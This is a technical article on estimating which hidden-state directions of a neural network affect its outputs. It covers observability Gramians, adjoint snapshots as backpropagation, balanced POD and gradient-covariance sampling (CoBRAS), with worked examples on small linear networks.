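# Estimating the observability subspace of a neural network with adjoint and automatic-differentiation snapshots

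## Hidden states, outputs and the directions that connect them

The observability subspace of a neural network is the set of directions in its hidden state along which a small change alters the network's later outputs. The hidden state is the vector of n internal activations that the network carries from one time step, or one layer, to the next. In a large network, n is in the thousands, while there may be only ten outputs of interest, or one. The practical problem is to find which small changes to a trained network's hidden state can alter its later outputs and which have no effect on them.

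One way to find how the hidden state affects the outputs is to nudge each hidden unit in turn, rerun the network and record what changes. Backpropagating from an output instead gives the direction in the hidden state that changes that output fastest. Engineers who model fluid flows get the same information from adjoint simulations, which run the transposed, linearised equations backward from an output. They call the vectors they record along the way adjoint snapshots.

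### One notation for several kinds of network

Let h(t) be the hidden state at step t, u(t) the input and y(t) the vector of p outputs. The network is then a pair of equations:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), u(t)),  y(t) = g(h(t)).

The function f updates the hidden state, and g computes the outputs from it. A rollout is one forward run from a given hidden state over a horizon of T steps. *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation* (Otto, Padovan and Rowley, 2022) uses nearly the same two functions for simulated physical systems, so its methods carry over to networks with little change. In that paper, the outputs may also depend directly on the input.

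A recurrent network already has this form, with t as time. A state-space layer, the building block of some recent sequence models, is the special case in which f and g are linear: h(t+1) = Ah(t) + Bu(t) and y(t) = Ch(t), where A, B and C are matrices. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) treats each such layer as a linear system separate from the nonlinearities and skip connections around it.

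For a feedforward network, t counts layers. Hamadouche and Hussain (2026), in *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests*, treat the input image as the initial state, each layer as one update, and the logits (the raw class scores) as the output. Unlike in a recurrent network, each layer has its own f, the width n may change from layer to layer, no new input arrives after the start, and the only output comes after the last layer.

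The choice of state affects which units appear observable. In *From Black-Box to White-Box*, Moon (2025) stacks the activations of all hidden layers into one long vector and differentiates the output with respect to it. Because the output depends directly only on the last hidden layer, every unit in the earlier layers gets an observability of exactly zero. In Moon's example with two hidden layers of two units each, both first-layer units get zero even though they affect the output through the second layer. The layer-by-layer interpretation avoids this problem because it follows a change at one layer through all the later layers.

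### Observability as a yes-or-no property

Rudolf Kálmán introduced observability for linear systems. A system is observable if its inputs and outputs over some finite time uniquely determine its starting state. *Neural-Inspired Measurement Observability* (Boyacıoğlu, Schwarze and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard test, which uses the matrix O formed by stacking C, CA, CA² and so on up to CA^(T−1), with T at least n. The system is observable if and only if O has rank n.

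The inputs are known, so one can subtract their contribution from the outputs, which leaves Oh(0). If some nonzero direction v satisfies Ov = 0, then the starting states h(0) and h(0) + v produce identical outputs at every step. If no such v exists, the outputs determine the starting state.

Suppose a network has two units, with output y(t) = h₁(t) and updates h₁(t+1) = 0.5h₁(t) + a·h₂(t) and h₂(t+1) = 0.5h₂(t). Over two steps, the observability matrix O has the rows (1, 0) and (0.5, a). If a = 0, the second unit never affects the output and the system is unobservable. The system is observable for any other value of a, so the observability test does not distinguish a = 0.001 from a = 1. This makes the test too coarse for finding which parts of a state matter.

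### The Gramian

The observability Gramian turns the verdict into a quantity. It is the n by n matrix W = OᵀO, where the raised ᵀ marks a transpose. For any direction v,

vᵀWv = ‖Ov‖² = the sum, over the T steps, of the squared change in y(t) when the state starts out displaced by v.

W is symmetric, so it has n perpendicular eigenvectors, and none of its eigenvalues is negative. A nudge of length ε along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes the outputs by a total squared amount of ε²λ. The larger the eigenvalue, the more a nudge of a given length moves the outputs. At λ = 0.0001, the combined output change is only a hundredth of the length of the nudge. If λ is zero, the outputs don't respond at any step within the horizon.

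In the two-unit network over two steps, the Gramian's eigenvalues are about 1.64 and 0.61 when a = 1, about 1.25 and 0.0000008 when a = 0.001, and 1.25 and 0 when a = 0. The eigenvalues therefore distinguish a = 1 from a = 0.001, while the rank test gives the same result for both.

The observability subspace is the span of the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are not negligible, and r is its dimension. To decide which eigenvalues to keep, Hamadouche and Hussain take the largest ones until they account for 99.99% of the sum of all the eigenvalues. A lower percentage would give a smaller r. Rescaling one output relative to the others also changes W, so r depends on the network and on the choice of outputs, units and threshold.

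The horizon is also part of that choice. *GHOST* (2026), a compression method for the Mamba2 sequence model, measures observability through the curvature of the squared output and keeps only the term for the immediate output. *GHOST* argues that this term dominates and that keeping it alone avoids a backward pass through time. However, this approximation misses delayed effects. In the two-unit network, it assigns the second unit an observability of zero whatever the value of a, because that unit affects the output only one step later.

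Control engineers often look at the smallest eigenvalues rather than the largest, because they usually want to reconstruct the whole state from sensor readings and are limited by the least observable direction. Boyacıoğlu and colleagues therefore measure *un*observability by the reciprocal of the smallest eigenvalue and by the ratio of the largest to the smallest. A zero eigenvalue is a failure for an engineer placing sensors, but it helps someone analysing a wide network because it removes a direction from consideration.

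The eigenvectors are generally mixtures of units. If y = h₁ + h₂, changing either unit alone changes the output, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves it unchanged. Moon reads the diagonal entries of the Gramian as the influence of each unit, which is correct for small changes to one unit at a time. In this example, however, both diagonal entries are 1, and the cancellation appears only in the off-diagonal entries.

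### The Jacobian and its two products

A nonlinear network has no single A and C to stack, but Boyacıoğlu and colleagues point out that the Gramian can be written entirely in terms of the sensitivity of each output to the starting state, which does not require a linear system. The matrix of these sensitivities is the Jacobian, J. With p outputs at each of T steps, J has pT rows and n columns, and the entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to the starting value of hidden unit j. The Gramian becomes W = JᵀJ, and for a linear system J equals O.

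In a nonlinear network, J depends on the state and inputs at which it is computed. Islam and Bhadani (2026), in *Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs*, study networks whose depth is a continuous variable and stress that the Gramian's rank test is exact only for the linearised model. Two states in different basins of attraction can yield the same outputs even where the Gramian has full rank. A common way to handle J's dependence on state is to average JᵀJ over the states that the network visits. This average, called the gradient covariance, replaces the Gramian, though each term still describes only small changes.

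With n = 4,096, p = 10 and T = 100, J has about four million entries and W has almost seventeen million. Automatic differentiation, which computes gradients in neural-network software, doesn't need to store either matrix. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes that practitioners rarely need the full Jacobian. They work with two products instead.

The Jacobian-vector product (JVP), Jv, takes a direction v with n entries and returns pT numbers, the resulting rate of change in every output. It describes the effect of a small nudge along v, and *You Only Linearize Once* (2022) introduces it in similar terms. The computation runs forward, alongside the network itself.

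The vector-Jacobian product (VJP) is wᵀJ, where w assigns a weight to each of the pT outputs. The result is n numbers, the gradient of the weighted sum of outputs with respect to the hidden state. This gradient shows how changes to the hidden state would change that sum, and it is computed backward from the outputs. Ordinary backpropagation is a VJP in which the output is a single loss.

In the two-unit network, a JVP with v = (0, 1) gives (0, a), so a small change in the second unit does not affect the present output and changes the next one by a times as much. A VJP with all its weight on the next output gives (0.5, a), the combination of units on which that output depends.

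Either JVPs or VJPs can recover the whole of J if one computes enough of them. One JVP for each hidden unit gives J column by column, in n forward passes, as the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) explains. One VJP for each output gives J row by row, as the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) describes.

Forward and backward passes differ when one computes only a few. The rows of J span exactly the directions with nonzero eigenvalues in W, and every VJP is a weighted sum of those rows, so each backward pass returns a vector within the output-relevant subspace. A forward pass tests a direction chosen beforehand, and in a space of thousands of dimensions, a direction chosen blindly will lie mostly outside that subspace. Otto and colleagues note that, for a linear map of rank r, one generally cannot identify the r relevant directions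 from sampled output values alone until the samples cover all n dimensions, whereas r gradients with randomly chosen output weights almost always suffice. The practical saving depends on r and on how much computation a backward pass takes.

### Why high variance is a poor guide

The most familiar way to find important directions in a hidden state is principal component analysis (PCA), which collects the states that the network visits, computes their covariance matrix and ranks its eigenvectors by variance. Fluid engineers call this method proper orthogonal decomposition. PCA does not use the network's outputs. In *Modal Analysis of Fluid Flows*, Taira, Brunton and colleagues (2017) list among its weaknesses that it orders directions by energy rather than by dynamical importance.

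Variance is closer to controllability than to observability. A direction is controllable to the extent that inputs can push the state along it. Hamadouche and Hussain, like *GHOST*, use the covariance of the hidden states as an empirical measure of controllability. A direction can have high controllability and low observability, or the reverse. Taira and colleagues warn that in shear flows, states with very small controllability may have very large observability. Balanced proper orthogonal decomposition (balanced POD) is meant for such systems. It combines forward and adjoint snapshots to keep directions that are both strongly controllable and strongly observable.

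Trained networks show the same mismatch. In *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023) trained two recurrent networks, one with small output weights and one with large, to produce a pair of outputs that rotate clockwise or anticlockwise depending on an initial cue. In the network with small weights, the two largest principal components were enough to reconstruct the output almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). In the network with large weights, they recovered almost none of it (R² = 0.005), and a good reconstruction needed eight components. Yet 90% of the variance lay in four dimensions in the first network and five in the second, so the variance alone would hardly have distinguished them.

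The output in these networks is a fixed linear readout, so its weight vectors are the gradients of the present output. A VJP returns them directly in both networks, however little the activity varies along them. The contrast extended beyond the rotation task. Across five neuroscience tasks, Schuessler and colleagues found that large initial output weights led to outputs that the leading components represented poorly.

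The opposite error, high variance without relevance to the output, appears in the image classifier that Hamadouche and Hussain trained on handwritten digits. Its last hidden layer has 256 units. At the 99.99% threshold, the layer's activity spans 248 dimensions, while the observability test finds 10. The ten logits are linear functions of this layer, so J has ten rows and at least 246 dimensions cannot affect the logits.

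A change along a direction with a large Gramian eigenvalue could alter the output, but the network's hidden state may never move along that direction in normal operation. The direction then explains little of what the network does, so the Gramian is not a complete ranking of what the network uses.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

The claim that a modest number of backpropagated gradients recovers these directions rests on different kinds of evidence. A proof can show that the gradients span the right subspace exactly for a linear system, or bound the error for a nonlinear one under stated assumptions. Experiments are needed to check whether a particular trained network meets those assumptions. Operation counts show how many passes each method needs for a given n, p, T and r, but most of the saving depends on how large r is in a real network, which the counts don't establish.

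Because the equations of simulated physical systems are known, researchers can compare a reduced model's predictions with the full simulation. Otto and colleagues did this for a jet flow with 100,000 state variables. Fluid simulations differ from trained networks, however, so researchers still have to measure in trained networks how quickly the eigenvalues fall off and how much the relevant directions shift from one input to the next. These measurements are limited because they rely on derivatives throughout, and a derivative describes an infinitesimal change.

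Direct perturbation closes that gap by moving the state a finite distance along a direction identified from the gradients, running the system forward and observing the outputs, preferably alongside those from a perturbation of the same length in a control direction. Zolman, Mokbel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Extreme Event Mechanisms for Prediction and Control with Sensitivity-Balanced Projections*, went further in simulated physical systems. They computed gradients by backpropagation, combined them with state snapshots to find sensitive directions, and built controllers that push the system along those directions. The controllers completely suppressed the extreme events under study. Such a result is causal evidence, unlike a spectrum of eigenvalues, but only for the directions, step sizes and starting states tested.

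## Theory for linear systems: backpropagation as an adjoint simulation

For a linear network, backpropagated gradients give the observability Gramian exactly. The proof takes a few lines of matrix algebra, and it also shows that an engineer's adjoint simulation and a programmer's backward pass are the same computation. With the known inputs left out, the network is

h(t+1) = Ah(t),  y(t) = Ch(t).

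### The adjoint recursion

After t steps the output is CAᵗh(0), so the observability matrix O, with its blocks C, CA and so on up to CA^(T−1), maps the starting state to all the outputs. Written out, the Gramian is

W = OᵀO = CᵀC + AᵀCᵀCA + (Aᵀ)²CᵀCA² + … + (Aᵀ)^(T−1)CᵀCA^(T−1).

Suppose for now that there is one output, so that C is a single row. Set q(0) = Cᵀ and repeat

q(k+1) = Aᵀq(k).

After k multiplications, q(k) = (Aᵀ)ᵏCᵀ, which is the row CAᵏ of O written as a column. The vectors q(0) to q(T−1) are the adjoint snapshots. Side by side, they form the n × T matrix Y = Oᵀ, so W = YYᵀ. With p outputs, the recursion runs once for each row of C, so Y has pT columns.

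*An Introduction to Adjoint Problems* (2024) derives the same recursion by regrouping a matrix product. Over two steps, the final output is CAAh(0). Computing this as C(A(Ah(0))) is a forward simulation, which must be repeated for each new starting state. Computing it as ((CA)A)h(0) instead works backward from the output to a row vector, (CA)A, that gives the final output for any starting state. Transposing the row vectors turns each multiplication by A into a multiplication by Aᵀ.

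### The same recursion in backpropagation

Backpropagation needs a single number to differentiate. Let that number be the last output, L = y(T−1), and let g(t) be the gradient of L with respect to h(t). The chain rule, applied from the end, gives:

- L = Ch(T−1), so g(T−1) = Cᵀ = q(0).
- h(T−1) = Ah(T−2), so g(T−2) = Aᵀg(T−1) = q(1).
- h(T−2) = Ah(T−3), so g(T−3) = Aᵀg(T−2) = q(2).
- The pattern continues down to h(1) = Ah(0), which gives g(0) = Aᵀg(1) = q(T−1).

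These are the steps of backpropagation through time, the standard way to train recurrent networks. Training then combines each g(t) with the network's activity to get the weight gradients. Here the weights stay fixed, and the hidden-state gradients are the result.

The match depends on A being the same at every step. The vector g(T−1−k) describes how the last output responds to the state k steps earlier, and the corresponding row of O describes how the output at step k responds to the starting state. When A is constant, these responses depend only on the number of steps between state and output, so they are equal, and a single backward run yields all T rows.

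The equivalence is well established. In *KPFlow* (2025), an analysis of how recurrent networks train, the discrete adjoint equations are exactly those of backpropagation through time. *Blending Optimal Control and Biologically Plausible Learning for Noise-Robust Physical Neural Networks* (2025) derives them with Lagrange multipliers, as control engineers often do. In the linear case, that derivation adds a term μ(t+1)ᵀ(Ah(t) − h(t+1)) to L for each step. Each term is zero when the states follow the system's dynamics, so the multipliers μ can take any value. Choosing them so that the effects of small changes to the intermediate states cancel gives μ(t) = Aᵀμ(t+1), with μ(T−1) = Cᵀ. These multipliers are the gradients g(t). For continuous-depth networks, *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2018) defines the adjoint state as the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state and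 computes it by solving a differential equation backward in time.

A VJP is the adjoint of the linear map that a JVP computes. As *Robust Automatic Differentiation of Square-Root Kalman Filters via Gramian Differentials* (2026) explains, automatic-differentiation software builds the VJP by transposing each elementary operation, so nobody has to derive the adjoint equations by hand for a neural network. Fluid engineers, by contrast, have often had to write and maintain a separate adjoint solver.

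The choice of L matters, though. If L is a weighted sum of the outputs at all steps, with weights w(t), the recursion becomes

g(t) = Aᵀg(t+1) + Cᵀw(t).

With time counted backward from the end, this is the adjoint system that *Reduced order models for control of fluids using the Eigensystem Realization Algorithm* (Ma, Ahuja and Rowley, 2009) drives with an impulse. An impulse corresponds to a loss that puts all its weight on the last output. A typical training loss puts weight on every step, so its gradients mix several rows of O, and their outer products do not add up to W.

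### A worked example with three units

Consider a network of three units with one output and a horizon of three steps:

A = [[0.9, 1, 0], [0, 0.5, 0], [0, 0, 0.9]],  C = [1, 0, 0].

The output reads only unit 1. At each step, unit 1 keeps 90% of its value and adds the full value of unit 2, while unit 2 halves. Unit 3 also keeps 90% of its value at each step, but it feeds only itself.

The backward run starts at q(0) = (1, 0, 0). Multiplying by Aᵀ turns any vector (a, b, c) into (0.9a, a + 0.5b, 0.9c). The next snapshot is therefore q(1) = (0.9, 1, 0), and the one after it is q(2) = (0.81, 0.9 + 0.5, 0) = (0.81, 1.4, 0). The three snapshots form the rows of this table:

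| Output | Effect of unit 1 | Effect of unit 2 | Effect of unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y(0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y(1) | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| y(2) | 0.81 | 1.4 | 0 |

A forward perturbation sweep fills in the same table by columns. Raising unit 2 by one and running the network forward changes the outputs by 0, 1 and 1.4, which gives one column, and each of the other units needs its own run. Filling in one row therefore takes three forward runs but only one backward run. With 4,096 units and one output, the whole table would take 4,096 forward runs or one backward run.

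Adding up the outer products of the snapshots gives the Gramian:

W = [[2.466, 2.034, 0], [2.034, 2.96, 0], [0, 0, 0]].

Its eigenvalues are about 4.76, 0.66 and 0, and the leading eigenvector is about (0.66, 0.75, 0). Unit 2 has the largest weight in that eigenvector, even though it doesn't feed the output directly, because its value accumulates in unit 1 over the following steps. Unit 3 has no effect on the output at any horizon, however active it is.

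A nudge of length one along the leading direction changes the three outputs by about 0.66, 1.35 and 1.59, whose squares sum to 4.76. A nudge of the same length along the second eigenvector, (0.75, −0.66, 0), changes them by about 0.75, 0.01 and −0.32. The effects of raising unit 1 and lowering unit 2 nearly cancel in y(1).

Backpropagating from the sum of the three outputs, as one would with a training loss, produces (1, 0, 0), (1.9, 1, 0) and (2.71, 2.4, 0) instead of the adjoint snapshots. These vectors still give unit 3 a weight of zero, but treating them as snapshots would raise the largest eigenvalue from 4.76 to about 18.

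Lengthening the horizon also changes the result. As T grows, W approaches the solution of the discrete Lyapunov equation AᵀWA − W + CᵀC = 0. In this limit, the three-unit network's largest eigenvalue rises to about 22.7 and the leading direction turns to (0.44, 0.90, 0), which gives unit 2 about twice the weight of unit 1. Ma, Rowley and Tadmor (2007), in *Snapshot-based Balanced Truncation for Linear Time-periodic Systems*, prove that stopping after T steps causes a relative error of at most ‖A^T‖² in the Gramian, where A^T is the T-th power of A, not its transpose. For this network, the bound exceeds 100% at three steps, which is too large to be useful, and falls below 1% at 32 steps.

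For a linear system of moderate size, one can solve the Lyapunov equation directly instead of collecting snapshots. Ma and colleagues put the practical limit at about 10,000 states. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* solves the equation for the linear systems inside state-space layers, where the theory applies without modification. But the resulting Gramian measures only how the state affects the layer's output, and the rest of the network may not use all of that output.

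### Balanced POD

Researchers in fluid mechanics first used adjoint snapshots as one half of a method for building small models of large systems. The method builds on Moore's (1981) *Principal component analysis in linear systems*. Moore objected that an arbitrarily small change to a model can alter the dimensions of Kálmán's controllable and unobservable subspaces, as in the earlier two-unit network. Moore proposed applying principal component analysis to the system's responses to injected signals, which leads to "internally balanced" coordinates.

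In balanced coordinates, the controllability and observability Gramians are equal and diagonal, and their diagonal entries are the Hankel singular values. A direction that inputs excite strongly therefore also affects the outputs strongly, so one can discard the weak directions without trading one property against the other. For a stable linear system, this changes the output by at most twice the sum of the discarded singular values, multiplied by the size of the input.

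Computing these coordinates exactly requires n by n matrices, which is impractical for a flow with 100,000 variables. Willcox and Peraire (2002), in *Balanced Model Reduction via the Proper Orthogonal Decomposition*, approximated both Gramians from snapshots. They simulated the original system and its adjoint, which they called the dual system, and kept the leading directions from each set of snapshots. They then found the eigenvectors of the product of the two low-rank Gramians, using software that needs only matrix-vector products, so they didn't have to form either Gramian.

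Clarence Rowley's 2005 version, which is what engineers usually mean by balanced POD, instead takes the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the combined snapshots. This avoids a problem that Ilak and Rowley (2007) explain in *Modeling of Transitional Channel Flow Using Balanced Proper Orthogonal Decomposition*. Reducing each Gramian separately, before weighing controllability and observability together, can discard a direction that is almost uncontrollable but strongly observable.

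In discrete time, with an input matrix B, the algorithm has five steps:

1. Apply a brief impulse through each column of B, run the system forward and record the snapshots X = [B, AB, A²B, …].
2. Start from each row of C, run the adjoint system and record the snapshots Y = [Cᵀ, AᵀCᵀ, (Aᵀ)²Cᵀ, …].
3. Compute the SVD YᵀX = UΣVᵀ. This matrix has one row per adjoint snapshot and one column per forward snapshot, so it stays small however large n is.
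4. Keep the r largest singular values and compute the balancing modes Φ = XVᵣΣᵣ^(−1/2) and the adjoint modes Ψ = YUᵣΣᵣ^(−1/2).
5. Form the small model, whose matrices are ΨᵀAΦ, ΨᵀB and CΦ.

It follows from the definitions that ΨᵀΦ = I, so each adjoint mode has an inner product of one with its own balancing mode and zero with all the others. Multiplying a state h by Ψᵀ compresses it to r numbers, and multiplying those numbers by Φ gives an approximation of h.

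Giving the three-unit network an input shows why the two sets of modes have different uses. With B = (0, 0.1, 1), the input drives unit 3 strongly and unit 2 weakly. Over three steps, unit 3 accounts for about 98% of the energy in the forward snapshots, so PCA would rank it first. YᵀX has singular values of about 0.37, 0.085 and 0, so two dimensions reproduce the effect of this input on the output. The leading balancing mode is about (0.25, 0.15, 2.48) and lies almost entirely along unit 3. The leading adjoint mode is about (2.48, 2.54, 0).

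Unit 3 does not affect the output, and the adjoint mode correctly assigns it zero. It appears in the balancing mode only because the input moves all three units together, so treating that mode as an output-relevant direction would wrongly suggest that unit 3 matters most.

Estimating observability requires only the adjoint snapshots. The left singular vectors of Y are the eigenvectors of W, ordered by their effect on the outputs, and the squared singular values of Y are the eigenvalues of W. In the three-unit network, Y has singular values of about 2.18 and 0.81, which square to 4.76 and 0.66. When n is much larger than the number of snapshots, one can compute the eigenvectors of the smaller matrix YᵀY and multiply them by Y, a shortcut that Taira and colleagues describe for flow data in general. The adjoint modes Ψ lie in the same subspace, but their order also depends on the forward snapshots,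 and they need not be perpendicular.

Building a small model does not require adjoint runs. Each entry of YᵀX has the form CAʲB, the response of an output j steps after an impulse, so forward runs alone can measure it. The Eigensystem Realization Algorithm builds the matrix this way. Ma and colleagues prove that it yields exactly the same small model as balanced POD, with roughly a tenth of the computation or less. But they point out that it cannot supply the adjoint modes. The model predicts the outputs correctly but does not show which directions of the full state produce them, so the algorithm cannot replace the backward runs here.

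### Systems with many outputs

The adjoint method needs one backward run per output. A classifier with ten class scores needs ten runs, but fluid engineers often want the entire flow field as the output. The number of outputs p then equals the number of state variables n, and the adjoint method needs as many runs as perturbing each variable separately.

Rowley's solution is output projection, which applies PCA to the outputs recorded during the forward impulse runs and keeps the m leading directions as the columns of a matrix Θ. The m numbers Θᵀy replace the p original outputs, and the adjoint runs start from the m columns of CᵀΘ. This projection gives the smallest squared error in the impulse response of any projection onto m dimensions. It let Ilak and Rowley treat a channel flow with 133,120 state variables using five or ten projected outputs.

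The projected Gramian never overestimates observability. For any direction v, it sums ‖ΘᵀCAᵗv‖² over the steps, and discarding part of an output vector cannot make that vector longer. The size of the underestimate depends on which inputs produced the recorded outputs.

Suppose that the three-unit network has a second output that reads unit 3, and that the input drives only unit 2. The second output then stays at zero in the forward runs. PCA finds a single output direction, which explains all the recorded variance, and the projection drops the second output. Unit 3 appears unobservable, although an output reads it directly and its true entry in the Gramian is 2.47. This omission is harmless for a small model of how the system responds to that input, but it is a serious error if the goal is to find every direction that could affect the outputs. Weighting the outputs at random avoids tying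 the result to a particular set of inputs.

### Units of measurement

An observability ranking compares nudges of equal length, so it depends on how length is measured. Suppose the software stores unit 1 of the three-unit network on a scale ten times coarser, so that a stored value of 1 means an actual value of 10. With the weights adjusted to match, the network computes the same outputs, but every gradient with respect to unit 1 becomes ten times larger. The snapshots are now (10, 0, 0), (9, 1, 0) and (8.1, 1.4, 0). The leading direction moves from (0.66, 0.75, 0) to about (0.997, 0.083, 0), so unit 2's component drops from the largest of the three to nearly zero.

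The rescaling does not change the balanced result. It multiplies the first entry of every adjoint snapshot by ten and divides the first entry of every forward snapshot by ten. These factors cancel in YᵀX, so the Hankel singular values stay the same. Willcox and Peraire gave this as a fundamental reason for using inputs and outputs together, since a reduction based on only one may depend heavily on an arbitrary scaling of the state.

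Ilak and Rowley prove the corresponding result for inner products, the rules for measuring lengths and angles in the state space. If a matrix M weights the inner product, the adjoint of A is M⁻¹AᵀM instead of Aᵀ. The observability Gramian becomes M⁻¹W, and the controllability Gramian gains a factor of M on its right. Their product, with the controllability Gramian first, does not change. With a weighted adjoint, the snapshot product must also include the weight, so the matrix to decompose is YᵀMX. Ordinary automatic differentiation uses the unweighted inner product, so YᵀX is correct there.

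Balancing still leaves the scaling of the inputs and outputs arbitrary. In an observability analysis, a direction with exactly zero effect on the outputs still has none after the state is rescaled, so unit 3 stays invisible and the rank of W stays at two. Rescaling can change the ranking of the other directions and any cut-off based on a percentage of the eigenvalue sum. A natural choice of scale for a trained network is to measure each unit in multiples of its typical variation, although this brings some information about controllability back into the ranking.

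### Changing Jacobians and finite nudges

A single backward run per output is enough to compute W = YYᵀ only if A is constant. In a nonlinear network, each step has its own matrix of derivatives, A(t). Backpropagation still gives the correct gradient with respect to each state along the run, but the intermediate vectors can no longer be used as gradients with respect to the starting state.

Suppose that the connection from unit 2 to unit 1 is active at the first step and inactive at the second, as could happen if a unit saturates. Backpropagating from y(2) gives (1, 0, 0), then (0.9, 0, 0), then (0.81, 0.9, 0). The last vector is the correct gradient of y(2) with respect to h(0). The gradient of y(1) with respect to h(0) is (0.9, 1, 0). A reader who mistook the middle vector for this gradient would wrongly conclude that unit 2 does not affect y(1).

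The remedy is to do a separate backward run from every output step. For systems whose matrices vary with time, Ma and colleagues count T runs and T(T+1)/2 total steps per output over a horizon of T steps. When T is 100, that makes 5,050 backward steps instead of 100. If the matrices repeat periodically, each output needs only as many runs as there are steps in one period.

Even with all these runs, the Gramian describes only one trajectory, and the error guarantee for linear systems does not apply to networks. Hamadouche and Hussain describe the ranks they measure in neural networks as empirical estimates and leave a general error bound for the nonlinear case as an open problem.

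Linearity also guarantees that doubling a nudge doubles its effect, so a result for very small nudges holds for large ones. This is not generally true of nonlinear systems, which affects both forward methods and gradients. *Non-Intrusive Balancing for Data-Driven Model Reduction with Oblique Projections* (2026) estimates the observability Gramian without an adjoint by reusing stretches of existing forward runs, each rescaled to start from a state of standard length. A nonlinear system generally could not produce these rescaled runs, so for nonlinear systems the method is an approximation. Gradients are most likely to mislead near a threshold. For example, a unit that is switched off and needs a push of 0.1 to switch on has a derivative of exactly zero, but a push of 0.2 may change the output.

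## Theory for nonlinear networks: averaging gradients along trajectories

A trained network has no single observability Gramian, because its Jacobian changes with the state and the inputs. For example, if a network has two hidden units and one scales the other, so that the output is y = h₁h₂, its Jacobian is the row (h₂, h₁). At the state (1, 0) the Jacobian is (0, 1), so only unit 2 affects the output, and at the state (0, 1) only unit 1 does. Each state has its own Gramian JᵀJ, and neither of these two describes the whole network. Similarly, if y = u·h₁, where u is the current input, unit 1 affects the output only when u is nonzero.

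If the gated network spends half its time at each of the two states, averaging the two Gramians gives 0.5 times the identity, so both units matter equally.

### The gradient covariance

Otto and colleagues built their method, covariance balancing reduction using adjoint snapshots (CoBRAS), on such an average. They begin with starting states and input sequences typical of the problem, run the system forward, and pick a time t at random from 0 to N. This gives a random state h(t), together with the inputs that follow it within the horizon. If J is the Jacobian of the next T outputs, y(t) to y(t+T−1), with respect to h(t), the gradient covariance is

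G = E[JᵀJ],

where E denotes the average over these random states and inputs. In a linear network J never changes, so G equals the Gramian W.

For a unit vector v, vᵀGv is the average of ‖Jv‖², the squared rate at which the outputs change along v. *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* (Constantine and Gleich, 2014) states that, for the single-output matrix, each eigenvalue equals the mean squared derivative along its eigenvector. Because squares are nonnegative, an eigenvalue is zero only if the derivatives of the outputs along its eigenvector are zero at almost every visited state.

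G therefore includes the relevant directions of all the visited states, and its rank can exceed the rank at any one of them. In the gated network, each JᵀJ has rank one and the average has rank two. At each state, a very small nudge along (h₁, −h₂) still leaves the output unchanged, but this direction changes with the state, so no fixed subspace can exclude it.

The matrix is older than CoBRAS. Constantine and Gleich trace it to Samarov's work on regression and to Russi's thesis on simulations of chemical kinetics. In Russi's thesis they found the name "active subspace" for the span of the matrix's leading eigenvectors. *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (2013) gave a theory for functions with one output, and Zahm, Constantine and colleagues extended it to several outputs in *Gradient-based dimension reduction of multivariate vector-valued functions* (2018). Engineers still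 use the one-output version. For example, *Identifying sensitivity-dominant parameters via active subspaces in reduced-order modeling of fluid dynamics* (2026) uses it to find the most influential parameters of fluid models. Otto and colleagues applied the idea to the function that maps a state to its future outputs. They also noticed that the projection Zahm and colleagues derived is the one balanced truncation produces when covariances replace the two Gramians.

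G is an *uncentred* covariance, computed without subtracting the mean gradient. Standard PCA software subtracts the mean, which can give the wrong subspace. For example, in a linear network with one output and a one-step horizon, every gradient is the same vector, so subtracting the mean leaves only zeros. An SVD of the raw gradients avoids this problem.

### Random output projections

Computing the whole of J at one state takes up to pT backward passes. CoBRAS replaces them with one. It draws a random vector ξ with pT entries, independently of the state, with zero mean and identity covariance. It then backpropagates from the sum of all the outputs weighted by ξ. The resulting gradient is g = Jᵀξ, and

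E[ggᵀ] = E[JᵀξξᵀJ] = E[JᵀE[ξξᵀ]J] = E[JᵀJ] = G.

The second equality holds because ξ is independent of J. The third holds because ξ has zero mean and identity covariance, so E[ξξᵀ] = I. Vectors of independent random signs or independent standard normal entries meet both conditions.

The three-unit linear network from the previous section shows the cancellation at work. Its three outputs have the gradients (1, 0, 0), (0.9, 1, 0) and (0.81, 1.4, 0) with respect to the starting state. Weighting them by random signs gives one of these vectors:

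| Signs of y(0), y(1), y(2) | Backpropagated gradient |
|---|---|
| +, +, + | (2.71, 2.4, 0) |
| +, +, − | (1.09, −0.4, 0) |
| +, −, + | (0.91, 0.4, 0) |
| +, −, − | (−0.71, −2.4, 0) |

The other four sign patterns reverse these vectors, which leaves their outer products unchanged. The average outer product is exactly that network's Gramian, but any one sample may be far off. For example, the all-plus gradient alone would give a top left entry of 7.34 instead of 2.466.

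Always using the all-plus weighting would repeat that error in every sample. *Shared active subspace for multivariate vector-valued functions* (2024) compared ways of combining the gradients of several outputs on one synthetic and four realistic optimisation problems. Some methods reduce the gradients to one representative vector, for example by averaging them. Others combine the outputs' separate gradient matrices, and summing those matrices worked very well. A random output projection estimates that sum without computing the individual matrices.

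The outputs can be weighted differently. If ξ has covariance R instead of the identity, the same algebra gives E[JᵀRJ], the form Zahm and colleagues use. With R = diag(10, 1), a squared change in the first output counts ten times as much as the same squared change in the second.

### The sampling algorithm

A backward run through a nonlinear network gives a gradient for each intermediate state, and because G averages over visited states, CoBRAS can use many of these gradients as additional samples. It does so by putting all the weight on one output step at a time:

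1. Run the network forward and store the states h(0) to h(N+T−1).
2. Draw a time t uniformly from 0 to N, a lag τ uniformly from 0 to T−1, and a random weighting η of the p outputs with zero mean and covariance T times the identity.
3. Start at the final time t + τ and backpropagate from ηᵀy(t+τ). After k steps back, this gives the gradient with respect to h(t+τ−k).
4. Keep the gradients whose state is among h(0) to h(N) and whose lag k is at most T−1. Discard the others.
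5. Divide each kept gradient by √ν, where ν is the number kept from this pass.
6. Repeat s times, divide everything by √s, and collect the vectors as the columns of a matrix Y.

The estimate of G is YYᵀ, and the left singular vectors of Y are the estimated directions. The covariance of η includes the factor T because each draw uses only one of the T output steps.

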